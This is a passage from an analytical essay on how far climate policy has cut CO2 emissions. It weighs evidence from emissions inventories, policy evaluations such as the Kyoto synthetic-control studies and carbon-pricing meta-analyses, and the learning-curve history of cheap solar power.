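Her view fits the record, because emissions recovered even from larger dips in the past. CSIRO gives falls of 3.3% when the Soviet Union broke up, 1.5% in the financial crisis and 5.7% in the pandemic. But Niklas Höhne of the NewClimate Institute, a German research group, told Boston 25 News that the global peak is near or already here, because the switch to electric vehicles, especially in Asia, is permanent. In the same report, the Australian climate scientist Malte Meinshausen pointed out that oil producers outside the Gulf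 have made enormous profits from the blockade and will spend some of them looking for more oil. Höhne could easily be right about the peak, but emissions in a year when the strait was closed are a poor test of his claim, and the first few years after it reopens will be a much better one.

### What clean energy has offset so far

In a *Nature Climate Change* study published alongside the 2026 budget, a team led by Le Quéré tried to separate the lasting part of the change from the temporary part. They estimated how much CO2 the world would have emitted without solar power, wind power and electric vehicles, compared this with actual emissions between 2019 and 2025, and extended the calculation to 2028.

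Estimates of the emissions avoided by solar and wind depend on which power stations would have run instead. MeteoWeb reports that about three quarters of the avoided emissions come from displaced coal power and the rest from gas. On this basis, solar and wind avoided 0.28 billion tonnes in 2010, 4.1 billion in 2025 and a projected 4.6 billion in 2026. About half of the avoided emissions are in China, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). Electric vehicles contribute far less so far, at 0.19 billion tonnes in 2025 and 0.24 billion in 2026. Only about 6% of the world's cars can plug in, and older cars take many years to wear out.

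The project found that, without these technologies, fossil emissions would have grown by 1.9% a year between 2019 and 2025, instead of 0.8%. Clean energy therefore prevented a bit more than half of the growth that would otherwise have occurred, and the project puts the share in 2026 at about two thirds.

The outlook to 2028 is similar. Economic growth and changes in energy use would add 2.59 billion tonnes of emissions between 2025 and 2028. Clean technology would offset 63% of that (1.64 billion tonnes) at current rates of deployment and 79% (2.04 billion) in the team's faster scenario, so emissions would still rise in both cases. A lasting decline would start only when clean technology offsets more emissions than growth and changes in energy use add, or when demand grows more slowly than the team assumes.

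Estimates of avoided emissions depend on whether clean energy replaces fossil fuels or simply adds to the energy supply. In *What if the world hadn't built wind and solar?*, Hausfather (2026) argues that renewables displace fossil plants that would otherwise have been built to meet the same demand. Critics conclude that renewables have replaced nothing, because fossil generation has continued to reach record levels. Wind, solar and other renewables apart from hydropower grew from 2% of the world's electricity in 2005 to nearly 20% in 2025, but coal generation set a record in 2024 and gas generation set one in 2025.

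Hausfather is mostly right. People in fast-growing economies wanted the electricity for factories and air conditioning, and would have got much of it from coal. But if cheap solar power led some people to use more electricity than they otherwise would have, the extra electricity didn't displace any emissions, and the estimate should be smaller. The total would also be noticeably smaller if solar had displaced equal amounts of coal and gas power instead of mainly coal, because coal power emits roughly twice as much CO2 as gas for the same electricity.

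Estimates of avoided emissions depend heavily on which power sources researchers assume had never been built. Deng and colleagues estimate that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes in 2025, about two and a half times Le Quéré's figure for solar and wind. The likely reason is that "clean electricity" also covers hydropower and nuclear power, much of which predates concern about the climate. The two sources differ by less than a percentage point on how fast emissions grew, but by about 6 billion tonnes on how much was avoided.

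Solar and wind were tiny in 2010 and now prevent emissions equal to a tenth of the world's total. Even if the true figure is much lower, this is strong evidence for a version of the partial-success reading. It is not yet evidence that climate policy was responsible, because the study measures what the technology displaced and doesn't cover who paid for its development.

### Countries that have peaked

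The world total is still rising, but emissions are falling in many countries. The table gives approximate figures for territorial fossil CO2, which is the fossil CO2 emitted within a country's borders.

| Country or bloc | Peak | Fall from the peak by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1970 | about 60% |
| United Kingdom | 1971 | a little over half |
| France | 1970s | about half |
| Germany | 1979 | about half |
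| European Union (27 members) | around 1980 | about 40% |
| United States | mid-2000s | about a fifth |
| Japan | 2013 | about a quarter |

These reductions are large and have lasted too long to be explained by the weather or the business cycle. But emissions peaked in Sweden, Britain and France before the Charney report, and in Germany in the year it appeared. No government was trying to cut CO2 then, so the more likely causes are the oil crises of the 1970s, the decline of heavy industry and, in France and Sweden, nuclear power.

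The main limit of emissions inventories as evidence is that they show how much a country emits and when its emissions peaked, but not why. Listing these peaks as achievements of climate policy credits it with changes that the oil crises caused.

The decline after the peak better supports the view that policy reduced emissions. In 1990, British emissions were only about a tenth below their peak, and German emissions had fallen by even less. Most of the fall in both countries came later, once there were climate treaties and then climate laws. The timing is consistent with an effect of policy, but also with the collapse of East German industry and Britain's switch from coal to North Sea gas, so separating these causes takes a different kind of study.

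The best-known attempt to count the successes is by Lamb, Grubb and colleagues (2022), in *Countries with sustained greenhouse gas emissions reductions*. They looked for countries whose emissions had fallen persistently, not only because of a recession, and found 24 in data up to 2018. Emissions in some had been declining since the 1970s, some countries' emissions fell when communism ended, and others' peaked later. Together, the 24 countries had cut their annual greenhouse gas emissions by 3.2 billion tonnes from their peaks. Between 1990 and 2018, the world's annual emissions of fossil CO2 alone rose by about 14 billion tonnes.

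The Global Carbon Project uses a different test, decoupling, which means that emissions fall while the economy grows. CSIRO reports that 40 countries passed it with a statistically significant decline over 2016 to 2025, up from 22 in the previous decade. They include the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and much of the European Union, according to Live Science. For the shorter period from 2019 to 2025, the number rises to 59 and includes Mexico, Colombia, Thailand and South Africa, according to MeteoWeb. If that lasted, it would mean that decoupling is not limited to rich countries that have finished industrialising. But six years is a short period, especially when it includes a pandemic, and CSIRO warns that not all of the 59 trends are statistically significant.

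The 40 countries produce 26% of the world's fossil CO2, and the United States accounts for half of that. Their limited share explains why emissions have peaked in so many countries but not globally. If these countries cut their emissions by 2% a year, emissions elsewhere need to grow by only 0.7% a year to offset the cut.

The future path of global emissions depends mainly on China, which emits 32% of the total. Carbon Brief's edition of Myllyvirta's analysis shows China's emissions on a plateau since a peak in March 2024. Friedlingstein told We Demain that one can hope this was the final peak, but that he is not yet sure and confirming it would take about five years of data. India's emissions, 8% of the total, are still rising, with a 4.4% increase projected for 2026.

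### The offshoring objection

A sceptic can reply that rich countries moved their emissions abroad more than they cut them. If a British steelworks closes and Britain imports the same steel from China, Britain's territorial emissions fall without reducing the global total.

Consumption accounts exist to test this. They start with territorial emissions, subtract those from making exports, and add those from making imports:

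consumption emissions = territorial emissions − emissions in exports + emissions in imports

Researchers estimate the last two terms by tracing each product through tables of trade between industries, which show, for example, how much steel goes into a car and how much coal power goes into the steel. The results come out a couple of years late and are less precise than territorial counts, so the figures below are rough.

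| | Consumption compared with territorial CO2, early 2020s | Fall in territorial CO2 since the mid-2000s | Fall in consumption CO2 since the mid-2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 40 to 50% higher | over 40% | about a third |
| European Union | about a fifth higher or slightly more | about a third | about a quarter |
| United States | about 10% higher | about a fifth | about 15% |

The objection is partly right. In all three cases, consumption emissions are higher than territorial emissions and have fallen less. It was a very good objection in the 1990s and early 2000s, when Britain's territorial emissions were drifting down but its consumption emissions rose until about 2007, so the territorial figures were badly misleading.

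Relocation does not explain the cuts since then. If emissions had only moved abroad, consumption emissions would have stayed level, but they have fallen substantially in all three places. For Britain, most of the decline since 2007 remains after counting emissions from imports.

Offshoring also can't explain the slowdown in the world total, which counts emissions wherever they occur. The drop in global fossil emissions growth from nearly 3% a year to 0.9% is a real change in what reaches the air.

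### Whether the decline is fast enough

A country can make real cuts to its emissions at home and still be cutting far too slowly. Britain is a useful case because it has one of the best records of any large economy and has set clear targets. By 2024, its territorial greenhouse gas emissions, excluding international flights and shipping, were about 54% below the 1990 level. It has promised to be 81% below that level by 2035 and to reach net zero by 2050.

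Britain's emissions fell by 54% over 34 years, an average of about 2.3% a year. They fell faster over the last decade, by a little over 3% a year, but to meet the 2035 target they must fall by about 7.7% a year for eleven years, more than twice that rate.

Emissions in 2050 at the old rate of decline depend on whether the annual cut is held constant as a percentage or as a tonnage. A constant percentage cut removes fewer tonnes as emissions fall, while a constant tonnage cut removes about 1.6% of the 1990 level every year.

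| | Below 1990 in 2035 | Below 1990 in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Same percentage each year | 64% | 75% |
| Same tonnage each year | 71% | 95% |
| Britain's target | 81% | net zero |

Both methods project that Britain will miss its 2035 target. For 2050, one projects emissions at a quarter of their 1990 level, and the other projects almost none. Past data can't show which is right. One reason for pessimism is that Britain got much of its decline by giving up coal power, which it can't repeat because it closed its last coal plant in 2024. But electric cars and heat pumps are only starting to replace petrol cars and gas boilers, which is a reason for optimism.

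The most influential criticism of decoupling is Vogel and Hickel's *Is green growth happening?* (2023). They examined 36 high-income countries and found that 11 had cut consumption emissions between 2013 and 2019 while their economies grew. To test whether the pace was compatible with the Paris Agreement, they divided the remaining carbon budget, the CO2 that people can still emit before warming passes 1.5°C, among countries by population. At the rates they had achieved, the 11 countries would take more than 220 years on average to cut their emissions by 95%, and would emit 27 times their share of the budget in that time. Vogel and Hickel conclude that calling this "green growth" is misleading, and that rich countries should stop pursuing growth.

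The 220-year figure assumes that emissions fall by a constant percentage each year, and it is not a forecast. At about 1.4% a year, cutting emissions by 95% takes that long. A country that kept removing the same tonnage as in its first year would need about 70 years. That is still far too slow for 1.5°C, so the paper's central finding holds, but its most quotable number depends heavily on the path the cuts are assumed to follow.

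The standard is also very demanding. By 2026, the remaining carbon budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C had shrunk to less than four years of global emissions. Almost any path for a rich country would exceed an equal share of that budget, including paths with much faster emissions cuts than any country has achieved in peacetime. The standard shows that rich countries have used far more than an equal share, which matters for fairness, but it is much less useful for distinguishing countries that are trying hard to cut emissions from those that aren't.

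The recommendation is the weakest part. British economic growth has averaged a little under 2% a year since 1990. Without that growth, emissions would have fallen by about 4% a year instead of 2.3%, provided emissions per pound of output had still fallen just as fast. That is barely more than half of the 7.7% that Britain's own target now requires, and a stagnant economy might not have replaced its power stations as quickly.

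## Policy evaluations: what climate policy cut

The partial-success reading holds only if at least some of the improvement in emissions was a response to the warnings. If a country's emissions fell only because gas was cheap, the fall is not evidence of how societies respond to warnings.

Most studies that try to isolate the effect of a particular climate policy after it took effect find that it reduced emissions, though modestly. *The effects of climate policies on emissions*, an OECD review of 187 such studies, reports a median reduction of about 5% a year compared with a scenario without the policy. The results vary widely, partly because the policies differ and partly because that scenario is hard to estimate.

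### How to estimate a counterfactual

The crudest method compares countries that have many climate policies with countries that have few. The first group is mostly rich and the second mostly poor, so their emissions would differ even without the policies. Statisticians adjust for income, weather and other factors, but they can adjust only for differences they have measured.

A better method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels:

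effect = change in emissions with the policy − change in emissions without it

If emissions fall by 2% in countries with a carbon tax and rise by 5% in similar countries without one, the tax's estimated effect is a cut of 7 percentage points. The estimate is right only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the tax.

When no natural comparison group exists, researchers can build one using the synthetic control method. Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, used this method to test whether the Kyoto Protocol cut emissions, including Canada's.

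1. They took 2002, the year Canada ratified the treaty, as the start of the "treatment".
2. They collected regions that had no Kyoto target. One version of the test used fairly rich countries without targets, and another used US states.
3. They gave each region a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, so that the weighted average matched Canada's emissions and economy before 2002 as closely as possible.
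4. They kept the weights fixed and calculated the same average for later years. This "synthetic Canada" is the estimate of what Canada would have emitted without a target.
5. They subtracted synthetic Canada's emissions from Canada's actual emissions.
6. They ran the same procedure on regions that never had a target, where the true effect is zero. They counted Canada's result as significant only if its gap, relative to how well the method had fitted before 2002, was larger than in all 19 of these placebo tests.

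Canada's emissions stayed within 3% of those of a synthetic Canada built from other countries. From 2006 to 2010, they were 11 to 13% higher than those of a synthetic Canada built from US states, but one of the placebo regions had a gap at least as large. Almer and Winkler concluded that the target had not measurably reduced Canada's emissions.

A fourth method, break detection, first uses a computer to search each country's emissions record for sudden falls that the economy and the weather can't explain. Researchers then check which policies began at about that time.

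### The dispute over Kyoto

Almer and Winkler ran the test on 15 Western countries and found no lasting cut in emissions in any of them. Earlier studies had found that Kyoto targets cut CO2 emissions by 7 to 10%. One of them, by Aichele and Felbermayr, used an instrumental variable, a factor that makes a country more likely to accept a target but should not otherwise affect its emissions.

Almer and Winkler think the earlier results are spurious. Emissions in the countries that took on targets had been roughly flat since 1980, while emissions elsewhere were rising. A difference-in-differences estimate that doesn't account for these trends will include a gap that was already widening before the treaty. They report that the apparent effect disappears once the earlier trends match.

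But in *The Kyoto protocol*, Maamoun (2019) used a version of the synthetic control method that estimates the effect for all the ratifying countries together, and found their emissions were about 7% lower than they would have been without the treaty. Two careful researchers using similar methods therefore disagree on whether the world's first binding climate targets reduced emissions.

Part of the explanation may be that testing countries one at a time is too weak to detect a modest effect. A gap of 12% was not significant for Canada, so a real cut of 7% could easily have gone undetected. Pooling the countries averages out some of the noise. Weak tests don't fully explain the results, though, because many of Almer and Winkler's estimates point to higher emissions. With US states as the comparison, French emissions in 2010 were 33% above synthetic France's. Kyoto probably didn't raise French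 emissions by a third. More likely, synthetic France had become a poor guide by then, because the shale gas boom and the recession were lowering emissions in US states, which would make any European country's emissions look high by comparison.

The IPCC sided with the optimists in its 2022 report on mitigation, stating that Kyoto led to "measurable and substantial avoided emissions". The evidence seems too thin for that much confidence, but a cut of a few percent is plausible. Even a 7% cut would have reduced emissions by less than a billion tonnes a year, because the largest emitters either had no target or never ratified. In a paper quoted in Climate Foresight's *Success or failure?*, Ralph Winkler describes Kyoto's goals as simply too conservative.

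None of these studies can measure a treaty's effect on the whole world. Almer and Winkler note that estimating the total effect would require a second Earth without the treaty. If Kyoto made governments everywhere take the climate more seriously, emissions fell in the comparison countries too, and the method would miss that reduction. Kyoto also let rich countries meet part of their targets by paying for cuts in poorer ones, which makes the comparison even less reliable.

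### National laws and carbon prices

The largest estimate of what policy has achieved comes from Eskander and Fankhauser (2020), in *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions by national climate legislation*. They counted 1,092 laws and government orders intended to limit emissions in 133 countries, and tested whether CO2 per unit of economic output fell faster between 1999 and 2016 where governments had passed more of them. Each law lowered this ratio by 0.78% in its first three years and by 1.79% after that. To get from these averages to a world total, they calculated what each country would have emitted without its laws:

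emissions without laws = actual emissions × e^(0.0078 × newer laws + 0.0179 × older laws)

By this formula, a country with ten older laws would have emitted about 20% more without them. Together, the laws cut global CO2 emissions by 5.9 billion tonnes in 2016, or about 15%, and by 38 billion tonnes over the whole period.

Acts of parliament account for nearly all of the effect the study finds, while executive orders have no significant effect on CO2. An older law cut the ratio by 2.43% in the countries with the strongest rule of law, but by only 0.27% in those with the weakest.

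The world total is much less certain. Eskander and Fankhauser count a minor efficiency rule and a national carbon tax as one law each, and assume that the thirtieth law has the same proportional effect as the first. The European Union passed 31 such laws for its members in the period. The formula implies that a country with 31 laws more than three years old would emit 74% more without them, which is hard to accept. Governments may also find it easier to pass climate laws when their emissions are already falling for other reasons, in which case some of the cuts attributed to the laws had other causes. Many of the older laws were mainly about saving energy, so even their real effects aren't all responses to climate warnings.

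*Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues, 2024) used break detection and estimated a far smaller cut. The researchers examined about 1,500 policies from 1998 to 2022 in 41 countries that produce 81% of the world's emissions, looking separately at buildings, electricity, industry and transport. Their model predicted each sector's CO2 from economic growth, population, hot and cold weather and the country's own trend, and compared it with other countries at a similar level of development. They found 69 large, sudden falls, averaging 19%. In 63 cases, a government had introduced or tightened a policy within two years of the fall. Together, these 63 cut emissions by between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes.

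The study does not show that only 63 of the 1,500 policies worked. About 70% of the matched falls in emissions coincided with two or more policies. The method also detects only falls of at least 4.5 to 13%, depending on the sector and group of countries, so a policy that cuts emissions by 1% a year for a decade could easily go undetected. The study controls for EU-wide policies, so the total leaves out most of their effect.

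The weakest step is matching falls to policies. If 1,500 policies were spread evenly over 41 countries, four sectors and 25 years, each sector in each country would have about nine. A random five-year window would then contain at least one policy more often than not. Finding a policy near 63 of the 69 falls is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, and some of those falls may have had other causes.

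The comparison between types of policy is probably more useful than the total. In buildings, bans and phase-outs coincided with average cuts of about 32% when governments combined them with other measures, and 13% when governments used them alone. Taxes, including carbon prices, were the only kind of policy that did about as well alone as in combination.

Carbon prices are also the most studied climate policy, because they have a clear starting date and often apply to some firms or regions but not their neighbours. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations on the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combined 483 estimates from 80 articles that met its standards, out of 16,748 screened. The estimates covered 21 pricing schemes, at least 17 of which cut emissions by a statistically significant amount. The average cut was 10.4%.

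That average is probably too high, because journals prefer striking results and small studies tend to get published only when they overestimate an effect. When the analysis is limited to the 30% or so of estimates with enough data to reliably detect a realistic effect, the average falls to 6.8%, which is the better figure. An earlier, widely cited review put the effect of carbon pricing at 0 to 2%, but it had no formal method for combining studies.

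Nearly half of the studies had a medium or high risk of bias, and 35 of the 80 articles were about China's pilot schemes. Those pilots appear to have cut emissions by 13.1% with prices below $8 a tonne, whereas the EU's carbon market cut them by only 7.3% at about $20. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues suggest that cuts are cheaper in China, and that companies take a new price as a sign of stricter policy to come. Both explanations are reasonable, but they also mean that the average is not a sound basis for predicting what a given price will achieve elsewhere.

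### Reductions that had other causes

Some of the largest falls in emissions on record had little to do with climate policy. After the oil shock of 1973, the French government built nuclear power stations very quickly to reduce the country's need for imported oil. Nuclear power grew from under a tenth of France's electricity to about three quarters by 1990, and the country's fossil CO2 emissions fell by about a quarter in the 1980s. France's response to the oil crisis is excellent evidence that a rich country can transform its power supply within twenty years, but it is not evidence of what climate policy achieved.

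The collapse of the Soviet economy had an even larger effect. By the end of the 1990s, the former Soviet republics were emitting roughly 1.5 billion tonnes less CO2 a year than at the start of the decade. Climate Foresight reports that the countries that later received Kyoto targets had together cut their emissions by 11.2% by 1994, three years before the treaty existed. Russia and its neighbours received targets based on their Soviet-era emissions, so they had spare permits to sell without cutting anything. Critics called these permits "hot air". Almer and Winkler left Eastern Europe out of their main test for lack of data, which also prevented the collapse from being mistaken for a success of Kyoto. When they applied their method to Poland separately, it detected the effect of the Soviet collapse, so the method can detect a large enough shock.

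In the United States, drilling companies learned to extract gas from shale, and from about 2008 cheap gas displaced coal. Because gas is the cleaner fuel, this cut US emissions by a few hundred million tonnes a year. The broad statistical models handle such events badly. Eskander and Fankhauser's model adjusts for factors that stay constant within a country and for changes that affect every country at once, but not for a gas boom in a single country. Carbon Brief's *G7 climate laws ‘cut emissions by 1.3bn tonnes in 2019’* applies their approach to the seven largest rich democracies and credits climate laws with 1.3 billion of the 1.5 billion tonnes by which yearly emissions fell after 1999. That leaves a net reduction of 0.2 billion tonnes for everything else, including economic growth, which raised emissions, and cheap gas, which lowered them. The split could be right, but the model includes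 no data on shale gas that could be used to check it.

A well-chosen comparison group gives a better estimate of a policy's effect. Ten northeastern US states started a carbon market for power stations, the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, in 2009, just as natural gas was getting cheap. A before-and-after comparison would mix the effects of the market and the cheap gas. States outside the scheme could buy cheap gas too, so the difference between the two groups should mostly be due to the market. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues report that emissions fell considerably more in the participating states, although the carbon price averaged only $3 a tonne. This comparison can still overstate the market's effect, because a participating state can import power from a coal plant across the border.

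Britain has had both kinds of reduction. In the 1990s, newly privatised electricity companies built gas plants because North Sea gas was cheap and the plants were quick to build, and coal's share of electricity fell from about two thirds to about one third. The government could count the emissions cuts towards its climate targets, but they were mostly a side effect. The second fall came in the 2010s, when coal almost disappeared from the grid. Stechemesser and colleagues found breaks in British power emissions in 2015 and 2016, shortly after the government set a minimum carbon price in 2013. The government had also subsidised renewables, tightened air pollution rules and announced the end of coal power. Falling gas prices helped too, but there is a strong case that climate policy had a real effect in this period.

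### The total beside world emissions

The IPCC's 2022 mitigation report credits climate policies with avoiding between 1.3 and 5.9 billion tonnes of emissions a year. The upper figure comes from Eskander and Fankhauser, so it does not independently confirm their result. *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2* (Bayer and Aklin, 2020) estimates that the EU's carbon market alone saved about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016.

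The table compares these amounts with world emissions in 2025, which were 38.4 billion tonnes of fossil CO2 and 58.4 billion tonnes of all greenhouse gases.

| Reduction | Billion tonnes | Share of one year's world emissions |
|---|---|---|
| All national climate laws, in 2016 | 5.9 | about 15% of fossil CO2 |
| All climate policies, per year, IPCC range | 1.3 to 5.9 | 2 to 10% of all gases |
| The 63 sudden falls that match a policy, in total | 0.6 to 1.8 | 2 to 5% of fossil CO2 |
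| EU carbon market, yearly average | 0.13 | under 0.5% of fossil CO2 |
| Soviet collapse, per year by the late 1990s | about 1.5 | about 4% of fossil CO2 |

The first four rows overlap, so adding them together would count some cuts twice. They also overlap with the 4.1 billion tonnes that solar and wind power avoided in 2025, because many climate laws work by promoting solar and wind.

The true figure for all policies is probably within the IPCC's range, and the upper end relies on an extrapolation that looks too generous. Even at that upper end, climate laws offset only about a third of the growth in CO2 emissions between 1999 and 2016, by Eskander and Fankhauser's own estimate. The policies were clearly more than symbolic but far too weak to stop emissions from rising.

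These totals may well be too low, because a subsidy that lowers the price of a new technology benefits buyers all over the world. Eskander and Fankhauser's model treats a worldwide fall in prices as background and does not attribute cuts abroad to the subsidising country. Studies with comparison groups also miss this effect, since cheap solar panels lower emissions in the comparison countries too. *Three Decades of Climate Mitigation Policy* (Hoppe, Hinder and colleagues, 2023) therefore reviews the effects of policy on low-carbon technology as well as on emissions. If most of the benefit of climate policy came through cheaper technology, single-country evaluations will have missed most of it.

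### What happens when governments reverse course

A policy that the next government repeals may achieve little in the long run. Canada repealed its Kyoto law in 2012, and Australia abolished its carbon tax in 2014, after two years. Emissions from Australia's main electricity grid rose the next year, partly because hydroelectric companies had run down their reservoirs to sell more power while the tax lasted. Eskander and Fankhauser's data can't be used to measure how long laws last, because the database keeps only the latest version of each law.

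The United States has rolled back several climate policies since the start of 2025. In January 2025, Donald Trump ordered the country out of the Paris Agreement for the second time. That July, Congress ended the tax credits for electric cars and cut short those for wind and solar power. In February 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency revoked its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from cars.

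Models of the 2025 tax law suggest that US emissions will be several hundred million tonnes higher in 2035 than if the credits had stayed in place. That is a serious loss for US climate policy, although it is less than 1% of world emissions. The measured effect is still unclear because developers hurried to start wind and solar projects before the deadlines, which keeps construction higher for a few years, and because the oil shock of 2026 makes the emissions data harder to interpret.

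How much a reversal undoes depends on what the policy has already built or closed. A carbon tax stops working soon after its repeal, as companies go back to the cheapest fuel. But wind farms keep producing electricity after their subsidies end, and demolished coal plants cannot reopen. Most of the emissions cuts expected to be lost in the American reversal would therefore have come from wind farms, solar plants and electric cars that nobody will now build or buy.

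## Cost studies: why clean energy became cheap

Climate policy may have done more good by making clean technology cheaper than through the domestic emissions cuts that evaluators can measure. Whether the fall in prices supports the partial-success reading depends on what caused it and why people paid for the early, expensive versions.

### The price record

Solar modules, meaning the panels without their mounting and wiring, have the longest useful cost record. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, put the cost of making them at $29.07 per watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. By 2024, a complete solar plant cost $0.69 per watt, according to pv magazine, less than the panels alone had cost in 2012. Chinese factories were by then selling panels for roughly $0.10 per watt.

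The usual measure for electricity is the levelised cost, the lifetime cost of building and running a plant divided by all the electricity it produces. The 2025 figures below come from *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026), a yearly survey by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), an intergovernmental body. The rounded 2010 costs are derived from the agency's percentage declines since 2010, as reported by SolarQuarter (2026). The battery prices come from Colin McKerracher of the research firm BloombergNEF.

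| Technology | 2010 | 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power, per MWh | about $400 | $44 | 89% |
| Onshore wind, per MWh | about $115 | $33 | 71% |
| Offshore wind, per MWh | about $210 | $78 | 63% |
| Lithium-ion battery packs, per kWh | $1,474 | $108 | 93% |

Costs are now falling more slowly. Solar power cost the same in 2025 as in 2024, and BloombergNEF expects battery packs to cost $105 in 2026, only 3% less than in 2025, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025).

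Some of the recent price falls may not last, because prices can drop below costs. Infobae's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026) reports, citing IEA calculations, that more than 90% of Chinese makers of solar components are losing money and that over 70 companies have gone bankrupt since 2024. Today's panel prices therefore somewhat understate the technology's cost, but even if they doubled, they would still be far below the 2012 level.

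### The learning curve

Researchers usually describe such declines with a learning curve, also called an experience curve or Wright's law, after an engineer who noticed the pattern in aircraft factories in the 1930s:

cost = starting cost × (cumulative output ÷ starting output)^(−b)

Every doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by the same amount, 2^(−b). The learning rate is the percentage by which the cost falls each time:

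learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

For solar modules, the learning rate since the 1970s has been about 20%, which makes b about 0.32. After ten doublings, a panel that cost $100 costs:

$100 × 0.8^10 ≈ $10.74

So at a 20% learning rate, ten doublings cut the price by 89%, but they require cumulative output to grow 1,024-fold. Each doubling takes as much production as everything before it combined, so doubling gets harder as the industry grows. Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, reports that the IEA expects the world to add 3,600 gigawatts (GW) of solar between 2026 and 2031. The world had between 2,400 and 3,000 GW at the end of 2025, depending on the counting method, so this expansion is only a little more than one doubling. At the same learning rate, it would lower costs by about a quarter.

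### What made solar modules cheaper

A learning curve describes a pattern without explaining it. Kavlak and colleagues tried to explain it by working out what goes into the cost of a panel. In simplified form, their model is:

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) ÷ (watts per module × share of modules without defects)

They filled in the numbers for 1980, 2001 and 2012. Over that time, the share of sunlight that modules converted into electricity rose from 8% to 15.2%. Their silicon wafers became almost two thirds thinner, and a typical factory's annual output grew from 1 megawatt to 1,000. They then calculated how much each change contributed to the fall in cost.

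| Change | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient modules | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Cheaper silicon | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon per wafer | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Fewer defects | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other factory costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

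No single improvement dominated, which may be why costs fell so steadily. When one source of savings ran low, engineers still had several others.

Kavlak and colleagues then assigned each improvement to a broader cause. They attributed 59% of the fall to research and development, 22% to economies of scale, and 7% to learning by doing (the small improvements that come from repeating a routine). From this they estimated that policies to expand the market, such as subsidies for buyers, caused about 60% of the fall. MIT News' *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power* attributes about another 30% to government-funded research.

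The 60% figure is uncertain. The researchers could not separate the effects of private and public research, so they split them evenly and credited market policies with the private half, along with all the gains from scale and learning by doing. If private research had no effect, which they consider unlikely, the policies' share would drop to about a third. They also attribute all market growth to policy, although some buyers of solar panels were unsubsidised, including the makers of satellites and pocket calculators. They estimate that up to 23% of the cost decline came from advances in other industries, mainly computer chips, whose makers worked out how to produce and slice silicon crystals.

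The percentages also depend on measuring the decline in dollars. The cost of a watt fell by $28, and $25 of that came before 2001, so the early years dominate the totals. Proportionally, though, the cost fell faster after 2001, since it fell sevenfold in the first 21 years and nearly fourfold in the next 11. Larger factories accounted for a much larger share of the decline in those later years, and a company would not build a factory 75 times bigger unless it expected to sell the panels. The case that demand made solar cheap is therefore much stronger for the years after 2001 than for the years before.

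### Who paid, and why

Cheap solar power counts as a response to the warnings only to the extent that the warnings led people to pay for it. Gregory Nemet's *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019) is the fullest history, based partly on interviews with 75 people in 18 countries. It describes how the United States, Japan, Germany, Australia and China each in turn contributed something different. The table lists the main steps and the motives behind them.

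| Step | Main motive |
|---|---|
| Bell Labs makes the first practical solar cell, United States, 1954 | Commercial: power for remote telephone equipment |
| US government research and bulk purchases, 1970s | Energy security, after the oil embargo |
| Japanese research programme, 1970s | Energy security and industrial policy |
| Japanese rooftop subsidy, 1994 | Energy security and industrial policy, with climate as an additional reason |
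| German feed-in tariff, 2000 | Climate and the environment, along with opposition to nuclear power |
| Giant Chinese factories, 2000s | Profit and industrial policy |
| Chinese feed-in tariff, 2011 | Support for a struggling industry, with energy supply and the environment as further reasons |

The American effort in the 1970s took place during Project Independence, the plan to end the country's need for imported oil. It produced the first learning curve for solar panels, according to lecture slides by Nemet. The Reagan administration then cut federal solar research sharply, just after the Charney report had given the government another reason to fund it. Japanese electronics companies kept the technology in commercial use by selling small cells for consumer products. After the 1994 subsidy, the cost of a Japanese rooftop installation fell by more than 65% in a decade, according to MacroPolo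 (2021).

Concern about the climate mattered most in Germany. A feed-in tariff guarantees solar power producers a fixed price for many years. Germany had a modest version from the early 1990s, which MacroPolo traces to the Chernobyl disaster, the growth of environmentalism and worries about energy security. A much more generous law followed in 2000, and its opening section listed climate protection among its purposes. According to Nemet, the law quadrupled the market, and German engineers developed machines that automated panel production.

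Chinese entrepreneurs, nearly all of whom had trained in Australia, built their solar panel factories largely to sell to Germany. They raised money from foreign investors, including US pension funds, and the Chinese state added tens of billions of dollars in cheap loans in 2009 and 2010. They wanted to build an export industry, but they could do so because German electricity customers were paying a high price for panels, largely for the sake of the climate.

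China's subsidies may also have slowed innovation. ITIF (2020), from an American technology think tank, argues that the subsidies drove innovative foreign companies out of business, and that patenting and research spending relative to sales dropped steeply afterwards. If that is right, the subsidies helped make existing kinds of panels cheap but may have prevented some better ones from being developed.

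Wind power and batteries have similar histories. Denmark developed modern wind turbines after the oil shocks of the 1970s, when many Danes also opposed nuclear power. Sony sold the first lithium-ion batteries in 1991 for video cameras, and sales of phones and laptops paid for most of the improvement over the next fifteen years. Climate policy contributed later, through subsidies for wind farms and electric cars.

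### Luck or response?

One can read the fall in clean energy costs as a delayed result of the early warnings. Scientists raised the alarm, voters in a few rich countries took it seriously, and their governments paid for an expensive technology until it was cheap enough for everyone. One can also read it as a lucky by-product of the oil embargo, the computer industry and China's wish for exports, with climate policy coming too late to deserve much of the credit.

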